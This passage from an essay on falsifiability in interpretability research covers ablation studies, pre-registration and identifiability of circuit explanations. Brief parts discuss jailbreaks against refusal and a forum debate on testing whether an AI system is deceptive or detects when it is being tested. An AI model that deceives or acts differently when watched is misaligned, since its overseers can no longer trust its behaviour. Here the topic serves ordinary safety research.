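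The choice of prompts matters even more. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the case studies they present are successes, and they estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A correct swap in a published example is therefore evidence about prompts for which the trace already made sense, and much weaker evidence about what would happen on a prompt a sceptic picked.

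## The view that most intervention experiments are weak tests

In the Dallas experiment, only one answer out of tens of thousands counted as a success. Sceptics worry more about another, more common kind of experiment, in which researchers remove part of a network, see its performance fall, and conclude that the part does the job they hypothesised.

Leavitt and Morcos made the general complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), before most of the swapping methods existed. They argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and too seldom state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and that some of the field's apparent progress has therefore been illusory. They think intuition can supply hypotheses, but they object to accepting an explanation because it feels right. Their case studies are saliency maps and single neurons.

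### Maps and neurons that looked right

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels in a photograph, that were supposedly important to the network's decision. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog's face. Most people will find that convincing because it matches their own idea of how to recognise a dog, but the network may have relied on the lawn. A map that highlighted the lawn wouldn't have counted against the method, because it might have accurately shown what a badly trained network relied on. Leavitt and Morcos point out that some popular methods produced much the same maps after experimenters had randomised the network's parameters, so those maps can't have shown much about what the network had learned. Looking at more maps of ordinary networks wouldn't have revealed this problem.

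The argument about neurons starts from a similar intuition. If a neuron responds to dogs and hardly anything else, it seems an obvious place to look for how the network recognises dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked whether such neurons matter more than others. They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (average on its favourite class − average on all other classes) / (sum of those two averages)

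A neuron with an average activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that is active only for dogs has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then set neurons to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. If the network relies most on selective neurons, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on small photographs, each unit was a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. There the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on a much larger collection of photographs, removing selective units didn't do more damage than removing others either.

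This example is slightly awkward for a sceptic, because the ablations exposed a popular idea to refutation, as Popper wanted experiments to do. The idea implied a positive correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the accuracy lost by removing it, but the correlation was close to zero in one network and clearly negative in another. The idea could fail this test because Morcos and colleagues compared selective neurons with unselective ones. If they had only removed one selective neuron and seen a small drop in accuracy, the idea would have passed.

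Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied within months that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. Overall accuracy barely changes in such cases because a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Across the network, removing more selective units caused larger losses of accuracy on the class that each removal affected most.

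Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy and replaced the refuted idea with a more specific one, that each unit matters to a few related classes. They report that the classes harmed most by removing a unit matched the pictures that activated it most strongly. Predicting in advance that bedrooms and youth hostels, out of 365 classes, would be harmed most would have been very risky. But the researchers judged the match by eye after seeing both the pictures and the damage, which is much easier than predicting it.

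Leavitt and Morcos's companion study, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), lists several other ablation experiments with conflicting results and suggests that the method may be to blame. If neurons duplicate each other's work, removing one of them shows little. Ablation can show whether a finished network uses selective neurons, but not whether it needed to learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing these neurons does more damage early in training than later. The claim that selective neurons are important was too vague for any of these experiments to settle, because it didn't specify what they were important for, or when.

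### How often removing anything does harm

Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses by how falsifiable they are, and rate a plain ablation claim as only average. Meehl's crud factor, which they don't mention, gives a reason to rate it lower. In a densely connected network most ablations change something, so "removing this part hurts the task" is a directional prediction that would come true half the time even if the theory behind it were worthless. In a trained network it might come true more often, because training tends to make the parts useful.

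The best count of how often a random ablation does harm comes from a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) experimented on a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They ran three games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on. They counted a transistor as necessary for a game if the game then failed to draw its first frame.

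| Games stopped by the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) Averaged over the three games, these figures imply that a random transistor is necessary for a given game almost exactly half the time. Someone who knew nothing about how the chip works could pick a transistor at random, predict that Donkey Kong needs it, and do as well as Meehl's worthless theory does with perfect data. Meehl's theory is right half the time because effects run in both directions, whereas here about half of the lesions do no harm. In both cases, a successful prediction is worth very little.

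A more specific claim is much riskier. If the same person claimed that a transistor was necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games, they would be right only about 2% of the time.

Networks that classify images seem less fragile than the chip. When Zhou and colleagues removed random sets of units, accuracy on any given class hardly changed. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. The contrast is partly due to selection, because the researchers found those units by testing which removals hurt that class most. Still, the random removals count against the strongest version of the parallel with Meehl. Most units may have some effect on most classes, but it is usually tiny, so predicting a large effect on a particular class is risky.

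The risk disappears again if the researcher can choose the class after seeing the results. In the network's last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image for patterns), for more than half of the units, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The claim "this unit is important for recognising some kind of place" would therefore pass the test for most of them.

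An ablation claim is riskier if it specifies the size of the effect, the task it should be confined to, or how the ablated part should compare with others. For example, a claim that one particular head in GPT-2 small matters more than the other 143 would be right by luck less than 1% of the time. Researchers report these details, though not always together.

| Study | Size of effect | Specificity | Comparison |
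|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Change in overall loss | Not the main measure | Selective and unselective units |
| Zhou and colleagues | Points of accuracy | Each class separately | Random units |
| Jonas and Kording | Game starts or doesn't | Three games | Every transistor |

All three studies measured these numbers without predicting them beforehand. A reader can use them to judge how surprising the next ablation result should be, but they don't make the original experiments risky in hindsight.

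More recent work does somewhat better than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticised. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the hypotheses of causal and mechanistic researchers as weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper sets a stricter standard for researchers who claim to have found the internal cause of a network's fault. The part they identify has to be stable, the effects of intervening on it have to be predictable, and the criteria for success and failure have to be clear.

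### Complete access to a chip

Jonas and Kording mainly wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover something that engineers already understand, rather than to measure the base rate of harmful lesions. Most electrical engineering students learn that a chip like this one fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using its arithmetic unit and a few small stores of data called registers. The researchers had the kind of access that makes optimists hopeful about neural networks. They had the complete wiring diagram, could record the state of every transistor at every moment, and could make perfectly clean lesions.

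Jonas and Kording's analyses didn't reveal how the chip works. The lesions identified transistors that only one game needed, but Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, because each is part of some simple general-purpose component, such as an adder. Recording the chip's activity didn't help much more. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones they examined played no direct part in setting it. Other analyses found real features of the chip, including its clock signal, but didn't show how it processes information.

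The Donkey Kong transistors also show a limit of specific predictions. Predicting in advance that a transistor is necessary for that game alone would be risky, and a correct prediction would rule out luck. But the same result would follow from the true explanation, which is that the transistor belongs to an all-purpose component that the other two games happen not to need while starting up.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) makes a related point with a parable. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that all the ones with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

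Optimists reply, with good reason, that Jonas and Kording never tested a stated algorithm. They applied general-purpose methods and examined the results. An engineer who suspected that a certain wire carries a 1 from the lowest binary digit to the next could force that wire on while the chip was adding 2 and 4. If the engineer is right, the chip should output 8 instead of 6. The simulation would allow this test, which would be risky in the same way as the modulo-113 swap. Jonas and Kording largely concede this. They write that if they had a way of hypothesising the right structure, it would be "reasonably easy to test", and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. They also say lesions would mean far more if the experimenter controlled exactly what code the chip was running. Wang and colleagues had something close to that control when they wrote prompts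 that differed only in the names and their order.

I think this reply defends testing successfully, but it doesn't explain where the hypothesis comes from. Engineers know about adders because people designed them, but nobody designed the algorithm inside a trained network. Jonas and Kording worry that the set of possible models of the brain is enormous, and that guessing and refuting may never converge if the brain isn't simple. The same could be true of a large network. Exact access makes it easy to reject a wrong algorithm, but this helps only if someone eventually proposes one that is nearly right.

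### When nearly every candidate passes

Comparing candidates is a weak test if the intervention is too coarse to distinguish them. For example, in a small exercise published on a research forum, the experimenters trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible subcircuit, formed by keeping some neurons and connections and deleting the rest. Several different subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs.

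To choose between them, the experimenters overwrote neurons that a subcircuit shares with the full network and checked whether both outputs changed in the same way. When the new values were within the neurons' normal range, one of the two leading candidates followed the full network slightly more closely than the other. When the values were far outside that range, most of the subcircuits passed. The more extreme test was easier to pass, probably because each neuron's output levels off for large inputs. A neuron pushed far enough gives nearly the same output whatever else is happening, so good and bad subcircuits respond in nearly the same way.

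They also overwrote neurons outside the subcircuit, which should not change the output if the subcircuit is the whole explanation. Both leading candidates passed easily when the new values were normal, but every subcircuit failed when the values were extreme. Those failures show that the excluded neurons can affect the output, but they don't help in choosing a subcircuit.

Transplanting activations between inputs gave a clearer answer, but only in some versions of the experiment. Several subcircuits got perfect scores for being sufficient to restore the right answer, and several got perfect scores for being necessary to it. One candidate scored highest only when the experimenters tested what the rest of the network could do without the subcircuit's contribution. Even in that test, variants of the candidate with the same neurons but different connections all got the same score.

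The experimenters could see how little a perfect score meant because they had scored all the alternatives. But nobody can list every subcircuit of a language model. A researcher who gets a perfect score from one of these checks on a single favoured circuit can't tell how unusual that score is without scoring other circuits too, as formal tests against random circuits do.

### What ten papers left unstated

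Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether researchers state their assumptions when they draw causal conclusions from such scores. They call these identification assumptions, a term from econometrics. For instance, when patching a head changes the answer, a researcher has to assume that the patch hasn't activated another route that is usually idle. Without that assumption, the change doesn't support the claim that the head normally controls the answer. Economists usually state such assumptions at the start of a paper. Lin and Liu complain that interpretability researchers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it made these assumptions unnecessary. The score measures what changed after an intervention, but not the reason for the change, which is what the causal claim is about.

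They picked ten papers by hand to cover circuit discovery and patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. The ten include Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification and two of the swapping studies, *Interpretability at Scale* and *Finding Alignments*. A single coder then went through each paper. Two of the abstracts made explicit causal claims without stating the basis for them, and the other eight only implied causation. The other three things they looked for were in the main text.

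| What Lin and Liu looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section stating the identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A falsifiability test | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear separation of validation scores from assumptions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both written to show how such scores can mislead.

The zero in the second row looks worse than it is. Every interchange intervention could have given the wrong answer, so some of these researchers certainly ran tests that their algorithms could fail. Lin and Liu mainly want tests of the method's assumptions, such as that no idle route has taken over.

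Even on that reading, the coding is open to dispute. Lin and Liu gave Wang and colleagues a "no", although Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit was complete and discovered the backup heads, a clear case of other parts taking over. Lin and Liu also describe them as patching ten heads, but their circuit has 26. Since only one person did the coding, someone else should check it, using the evidence Lin and Liu have published for each code.

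The first row has a different weakness, because a section headed "Identification Assumptions" is a convention of another field, and finding one in any of the ten papers would have been surprising. The six papers that partly discuss their assumptions are more informative, since they suggest that researchers often know about the problem but don't deal with it systematically.

Two people then coded 30 papers for Lin and Liu and again found no dedicated section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can hardly show whether the paper has such a section, so this part of the audit was barely a test by the standard of risk. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers were counted as using a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its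 assumptions, only modestly better than chance.

A hand-picked sample of ten can't show how common these omissions are across the field, and Lin and Liu say so. Even a random sample of ten would be too small, because if a quarter of all papers had the section, there would still be roughly a 6% chance of drawing ten papers that all lacked it. The audit also doesn't show that any of the causal claims are false, since an assumption can be true even if no one writes it down.

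The ten papers provide examples, and the case for disclosure doesn't depend on how typical they are. If Wang and colleagues had publicly predicted before their ablation that no other heads would take over from the name movers, the result would have refuted that prediction.

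## Two views on forecasting from mechanisms

Some researchers and philosophers would always require that kind of advance commitment. They think a claim about a mechanism has been seriously tested only when it has correctly predicted cases that nobody used to find the mechanism. Others doubt that anyone can forecast a network's behaviour from knowledge of its insides, because running a complex system may be the quickest way to learn what it does. If they are right, most claims about mechanisms will fail such tests.

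### Fitting results you already have

Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation, in which someone builds a theory to fit a known result, from prediction, in which the theory implies a result that its author did not use to build it. A correct prediction seems better evidence for the theory, but it isn't obvious why, since the theory and the result may be the same in both cases. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a data set along with the real pattern. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points, errors included, but it will probably miss an eleventh.

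Searching through many explanations has the same effect. In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 worthless hypotheses about what controls a network's yes-or-no answers and tests them all on ten prompts. Each hypothesis has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them does. If one does, the researcher can report its perfect record, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating that record on ten new prompts.

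Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the researcher has failed to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is valuable as evidence that the researcher did guard against it, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the new data. The prediction adds less if we already knew that the researcher's safeguards were good.

Network researchers can easily guard against sampling error, because a script can generate 100,000 prompts. But if all the prompts come from the same few templates, an explanation may still fit some peculiarity of those templates. Testing it on a held-out tenth of the prompts won't expose this, because those prompts share the peculiarity, but testing a prediction about a different kind of prompt could.

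*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2021) argues that data a theory was built to accommodate are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated than data it predicted. Someone who has publicly predicted a result may be tempted to manipulate the data to match, whereas someone who already has the data can adjust the theory. This is less of a worry for networks with public files, because a sceptic can rerun the experiment.

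In the version published in 2025, Dellsén notes that early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by time. Timing is a poor guide for networks because training fixes a network's output on every possible prompt, and a researcher can check any of these outputs in seconds. Network researchers may therefore be tempted to run an experiment privately and register the "prediction" afterwards, which a psychologist can't do with students who haven't been recruited yet.

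*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, describes a fairly strict form of pre-registration. For each model, the researchers saved a time-stamped document before computing any result on the held-back data. It specified how they would split the data, which layers they would test, how they would find the direction in which to push the activations, and six predictions with a numerical pass mark for each. One measure was how far an intervention changed the model's preference for the sign it had written over the opposite sign. The researchers tested each prediction once on the held-back data and reported the misses too. They took these precautions because a causal claim is "easy to overfit", since someone who measures enough things will find something that looks like control. The time stamps show the order in which the documents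 appeared, but readers still have to trust that nobody ran the tests early.

### Predictions an untrained network would fail

A prediction about new cases can still be too easy. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, give a recipe for harder ones. They complain that many interpretability researchers locate a part that affects some behaviour without saying what the part does. They cite a study that located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. Intervening on those layers did not edit the facts as expected, so knowing the location wasn't enough to predict the intervention's effect.

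Their running example is how a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". An explanation should define the task, give an algorithm for it, break the algorithm into basic operations and say which parts of the network carry them out. Researchers then test the explanation as follows.

1. State a hypothesis about each element of the mechanism. One hypothesis might be that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about France at the token "France". They would do this like a memory of paired keys and values, in which a key detects a pattern and its value supplies the associated information.
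2. Derive predictions. At least one key should respond strongly to "France", and the matching value should make words related to France, such as "Paris", more likely.
3. Check that these predictions differ from those for a reasonable baseline, at the very least an untrained network.
4. Check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same results, and compare the two.
5. Ask how likely the method would be to reveal the mechanism's absence if it were absent. This is Mayo's severity requirement.

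The third step matters because networks have so many parts. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLPs, or 36,864 in all. If each neuron in an untrained copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding to "France" strongly enough to count as a key, about 37 would qualify. So finding a key is a very weak test by itself. Requiring the same neuron to promote words about France makes the test riskier, since a neuron with random parameters would do this only by luck.

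For the fifth step, Vilas and colleagues suggest trying the method on a system whose design is known, much as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. They also want mechanisms to explain failures. A model may fail to recall a fact because the fact was missing from its training data, or because the prompt was badly worded. These failures presumably have different internal causes, and a good explanation should distinguish between them. Finally, researchers should say which kinds of facts and which models the explanation is meant to cover. Vilas and colleagues don't specify how far a result must differ from the baseline to pass, so researchers have to choose that threshold themselves.

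The network's own track record is another useful baseline. Someone who knows that a network got 99% of past prompts right can forecast about 99% on similar prompts without knowing any mechanism, so knowing the mechanism helps only if it lets them forecast something they couldn't forecast from the record. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* looking for the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, including unexpected behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown.

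For example, Gross and colleagues trained networks to name the largest of four numbers. Attention to a number grows by a factor of only about 3.4 with each increase of one, so in the input 62, 62, 62 and 63, the 63 would get about 53% of the attention and the three 62s would share the rest. The mechanism implies that mistakes should be more common on inputs like this one than on 20, 20, 20 and 63. The overall accuracy of 99.92% does not indicate where the mistakes are.

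### From the prompts tested to the prompts that matter

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask what researchers can conclude from each kind of causal evidence. They apply Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, interventions and counterfactuals to a model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway.

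| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Overwriting those activations changes how often it refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
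| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other inputs |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network, because a researcher can change an activation and rerun the same prompt to see what would have happened. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, the researcher needs to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

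Their argument about generalisation is stronger. An intervention experiment usually measures an average effect over the prompts tested, and applying the result to other prompts requires an assumption about what stays the same. One of their examples is a set of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. Suppose all the praise concerns films and all the complaints concern restaurants. A feature that separates the two groups may represent sentiment, topic or a mixture of both, and a million more texts of the same kind wouldn't settle which. A single complaint about a film would be more informative, because the explanations make different predictions about it.

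Researchers who state such an assumption can therefore say in advance where their claim should hold and what should go wrong if the assumption is false. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point against the pragmatic view that interpretability only needs to succeed on well-chosen practice tasks. They argue that success on a practice task supports a broader claim only if researchers can rule out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real one.

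Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing how strongly each claim was worded with how strong its evidence was. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the coding depended on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", and because they attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary. Their scheme helps to identify which predictions should follow from a claim, but it doesn't test them.

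### A trial on 300 new networks

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate and applies it to a mechanism in Elman networks. These networks, a simple design from 1990, read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. The mechanism concerns "input-invariant dimensions", which are parts of that list that don't vary with the input.

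In the Predict stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers how to score it before generating the test data, and tests it blind on new networks. Bugaud used 300 new networks and reports an AUROC of 0.97. This means the prediction correctly ranks a randomly chosen network with the predicted outcome above one without it 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bugaud also registered a cut-off for turning the ranking into yes-or-no predictions. At that cut-off, 97.8% of the flagged networks had the outcome, and they made up 92.0% of all the networks that had it. The 97.8% is less impressive if the outcome was common. If 90% of the networks had it, someone who flagged every network would be right 90% of the time and miss none. The AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common the outcome was.

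Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses because they missed preregistered thresholds. That is reassuring, since many tests in this field have no threshold for passing. But two hypotheses passing would not be very impressive by itself. If all 15 were worthless and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least two would pass about 17% of the time. An AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks is much harder to explain by luck.

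The Intervene stage calls for experiments with proper controls and several strengths of intervention. Bugaud altered the networks' parameters, which the paper calls weight surgery, and the predicted break occurred in all 393 cases (p < 10⁻⁴²). A p-value this small can be less informative than it looks. If surgery on any part of these networks caused a break 78% of the time, the chance of 393 breaks in a row would still be only about 10⁻⁴². It is more important to know how often similar surgery elsewhere causes the same break. Bugaud controlled for confounds, and the procedure requires researchers to report effect sizes as well as p-values.

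In the Validate stage, the researcher checks whether the claim still holds under different conditions with the same settings. Bugaud reports success in 160 of 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. If the cases were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 1.9% with 95% confidence. Keeping the settings fixed makes the result more convincing than the 86% that Redwood Research reached by revising its induction hypothesis.

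Together, these tests are unusually risky, and the mechanism passed them. But Elman networks are tiny and simple compared with modern language models, which is why one researcher could test hundreds of them. The predictions were also about new networks, not new inputs to one network. They therefore support a claim about what networks of this kind tend to do, whereas a company that has deployed one model wants to know how that model will respond to inputs nobody has tried.

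The website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, lists the work, but it also lists workshop papers, so this may not be a main-conference paper. All the figures come from Bugaud, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Bugaud has released a software package and a demonstration that should make replication easier.

### The argument that there is no shortcut

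*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that detailed knowledge of an advanced AI system's internals probably won't let anyone predict its behaviour reliably. It bases this on computational irreducibility, an idea it takes from work on ecology by Beckage and colleagues.

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without working through the steps in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip those steps, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. A system can be irreducible without being random, even if its rules are simple and its starting point is known exactly. Exact access to a network therefore doesn't answer the argument, since a researcher may know every weight and still have no shortcut for predicting what the network will do.

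Beckage and colleagues give three reasons why ecosystems are often irreducible: nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter, the parts interact in complex ways, and the system can create entirely new situations. The essay argues that all three probably apply to advanced AI systems acting in the world. It also quotes the ecologists' observation that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even if they could not have predicted it. If networks are like this, researchers could keep finding convincing mechanisms to explain each surprise without ever forecasting the next one.

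The essay's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards, whose failure it attributes to irreducibility. Commenters replied that bad management and excessive ambition might equally explain the failure, and that network researchers have far better access to the systems they study than neuroscientists do. The essay had already argued that easier access would speed up progress only moderately, because the system would remain irreducible. But the two sides disagree about whether a network is irreducible in the relevant respects, and the essay supports its answer by analogy, without a proof or a measurement.

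One commenter objected that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Chemists and ecologists both use simplified models, but chemists predict well under new conditions and ecologists poorly. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are very easy to repeat. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs are an example of a matter of degree, since skipping more of the computation generally weakened the guarantee.

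### Coarse predictions

Both sides accept that people can sometimes predict the overall behaviour of a system they can't predict in detail. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, yet the ideal gas law relates its pressure to its temperature. An ecologist may not know which tree species will fill a particular gap in a forest, but can still roughly predict the forest's composition. One commenter gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Someone who learned from its internals that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions could guess that it plays well, without predicting a single move.

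The essay agrees that such predictions can succeed, but expects most of them to give only the direction of an effect, such as that voter turnout rises during a national crisis. If so, they would not be very risky tests.

Coarse predictions can still be precise. The gas law gives a number for the pressure. Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology implies that most sexually reproducing species should produce about equal numbers of male and female offspring, but it does not predict which offspring will be male. The essay also discusses this example, but describes such cases as extremely rare. A researcher could similarly forecast a network's error rate on a new class of prompts to within two percentage points without predicting which prompts it will get wrong.

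A coarse prediction can also come from a detailed understanding. Several commenters expected that researchers could use detailed findings to answer broad questions, such as whether a system is deceptive. Williams and colleagues add that no single level of description is the mechanistic one, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. There may be a shortcut at a higher level even if nobody can find one at the level of individual parameters.

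### When running the network is no substitute

For a single prompt that is already available, running the network is nearly always the best way to find out what it will do. GPT-2 small produces an output in a fraction of a second, and nobody would work out that output by hand from a circuit. A correct prediction in this case is useful as a test of the mechanism, but not as a forecast.

Researchers can't try every input. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. They can test a sample, but samples often miss rare failures. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A company with a hundred million users would still see that failure often, and someone searching for it might find it sooner. Knowing the mechanism could help researchers choose which prompts to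 try, or support a guarantee that covers every possible prompt.

Sometimes the relevant input isn't available, or is too dangerous to use. In the essay's discussion, a commenter asked how anyone could test whether a system is deceptive without giving it an opportunity to act on the deception. The testers would have to make a fake opportunity look real to the system, which may be difficult. A researcher might instead look for an internal computation that checks whether the system is being tested, change its result and see whether the behaviour changes. The commenter admitted that this was unrealistically optimistic. The essay's author replied that it would be better to make experiments safer, much as virologists use high-security laboratories. Another commenter warned that some dangers might come from the system's interaction with the outside world, and that looking at its internals alone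 wouldn't reveal those dangers.

A forecast can also be about a network that hasn't been trained yet. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports blind forecasts of when small networks would acquire induction, the pattern-copying ability in Redwood Research's experiment. Most of the work used two-layer networks trained on invented languages, along with public models of up to a billion parameters. The researchers fixed three blind tests before the training runs for them existed, and made a separate forecast for each run. One result passed its registered threshold by only 0.01. The researchers had also registered outcomes that would count against their predictions, and two of these occurred.

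One of those failures concerned a mechanism. The researchers correctly predicted that harder languages would bring back false alarms, in which the method wrongly forecasts induction. But their prediction about the internal mechanism behind this effect failed in one group of networks.

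## Whether interventions can tell one mechanism from its rivals

A prediction can also succeed when the claim it tests is false. In the modulo-113 example, luck would produce the predicted answer less than 1% of the time, but a place that held the first two numbers separately would give the same answer as one that held their sum.

Suppose a researcher assigns a 10% probability to the claimed mechanism, 10% to one particular rival, and 80% to everything else. An experiment is certain to produce a particular result if either mechanism is true, and has a 1% chance of producing it otherwise. When the result appears, the probability of each mechanism rises to about 48%. If nobody had thought of the rival, the same result would have seemed to raise the probability of the claimed mechanism to about 92%. The test was also less risky than it looked, because the result had about a 12% chance of appearing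 if the claim were false, rather than 1%, and nearly all of that chance came from the rival. Repeating the experiment wouldn't separate the two mechanisms, because both predict the same result every time.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria.

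### Every explanation of a six-neuron network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or, like the one in the forum exercise, but has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its inputs are zeros and ones with a little random noise, and it gets every answer right.

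Méloux and colleagues study two strategies. In what they call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, roughly as Wang and colleagues did with the names. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where swaps make the network give the algorithm's answers, as Geiger and colleagues did.

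For the first strategy, a circuit passed if it computed exclusive-or perfectly by itself. An interpretation then had to label ranges of each neuron's activation as 0 or 1 and assign the neuron a logic gate, such as "or", that always agreed with those labels. For example, if a neuron is assigned "or" and the activations of its two input neurons are labelled 0 and 1, its own activation has to fall in the range labelled 1.

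For the second strategy, the researchers tried only two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. An algorithm passed at a given set of neurons if every swap there produced the algorithm's answer.

| What the researchers looked for | How many passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute exclusive-or | 85 |
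| Interpretations whose gates match the activations | 25 |
| Algorithms, out of the two tried | 2 |
| Ways of locating those algorithms in the network | 159 |

Luck can't plausibly explain the last row. Ignoring the noise, there are 32 possible swaps, as in the earlier example with two true-or-false inputs. If each swap's outcome were a coin toss, a perfect score would occur about once in four billion attempts. The 159 perfect scores came from the network's structure, but they still didn't show which algorithm it uses.

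Rival explanations can pass tests on exclusive-or unusually easily, because the task has only four basic inputs and a yes-or-no output. A language task gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail, but a language model also contains far more circuits that could serve as rival explanations. The study shows that many explanations can score perfectly, but it doesn't show how many would do so in a larger network.

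### Learning where to swap

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments*. Researchers can use it to learn what to swap when one value is spread across several neurons.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network stores a value as the sum of two neurons' activations, which are 5 and 1 in the base run and 2 and 8 in the source run. Copying one neuron would transfer only part of the value. The experimenter instead describes each pair by its sum and its difference, which gives 6 and 4 for the base and 10 and −6 for the source. Combining the source's sum of 10 with the base's difference of 4 gives new activations of 7 and 3. Together these carry the source's value, although neither number occurred in either run.

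The search finds such combinations automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe its five main steps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its intermediate values, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates the value may occupy.
2. Start with a reversible map that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates, as the sum and difference did.
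3. Convert the activations from a base run and a source run, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, convert back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer and adjust the map slightly to reduce the mismatch. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
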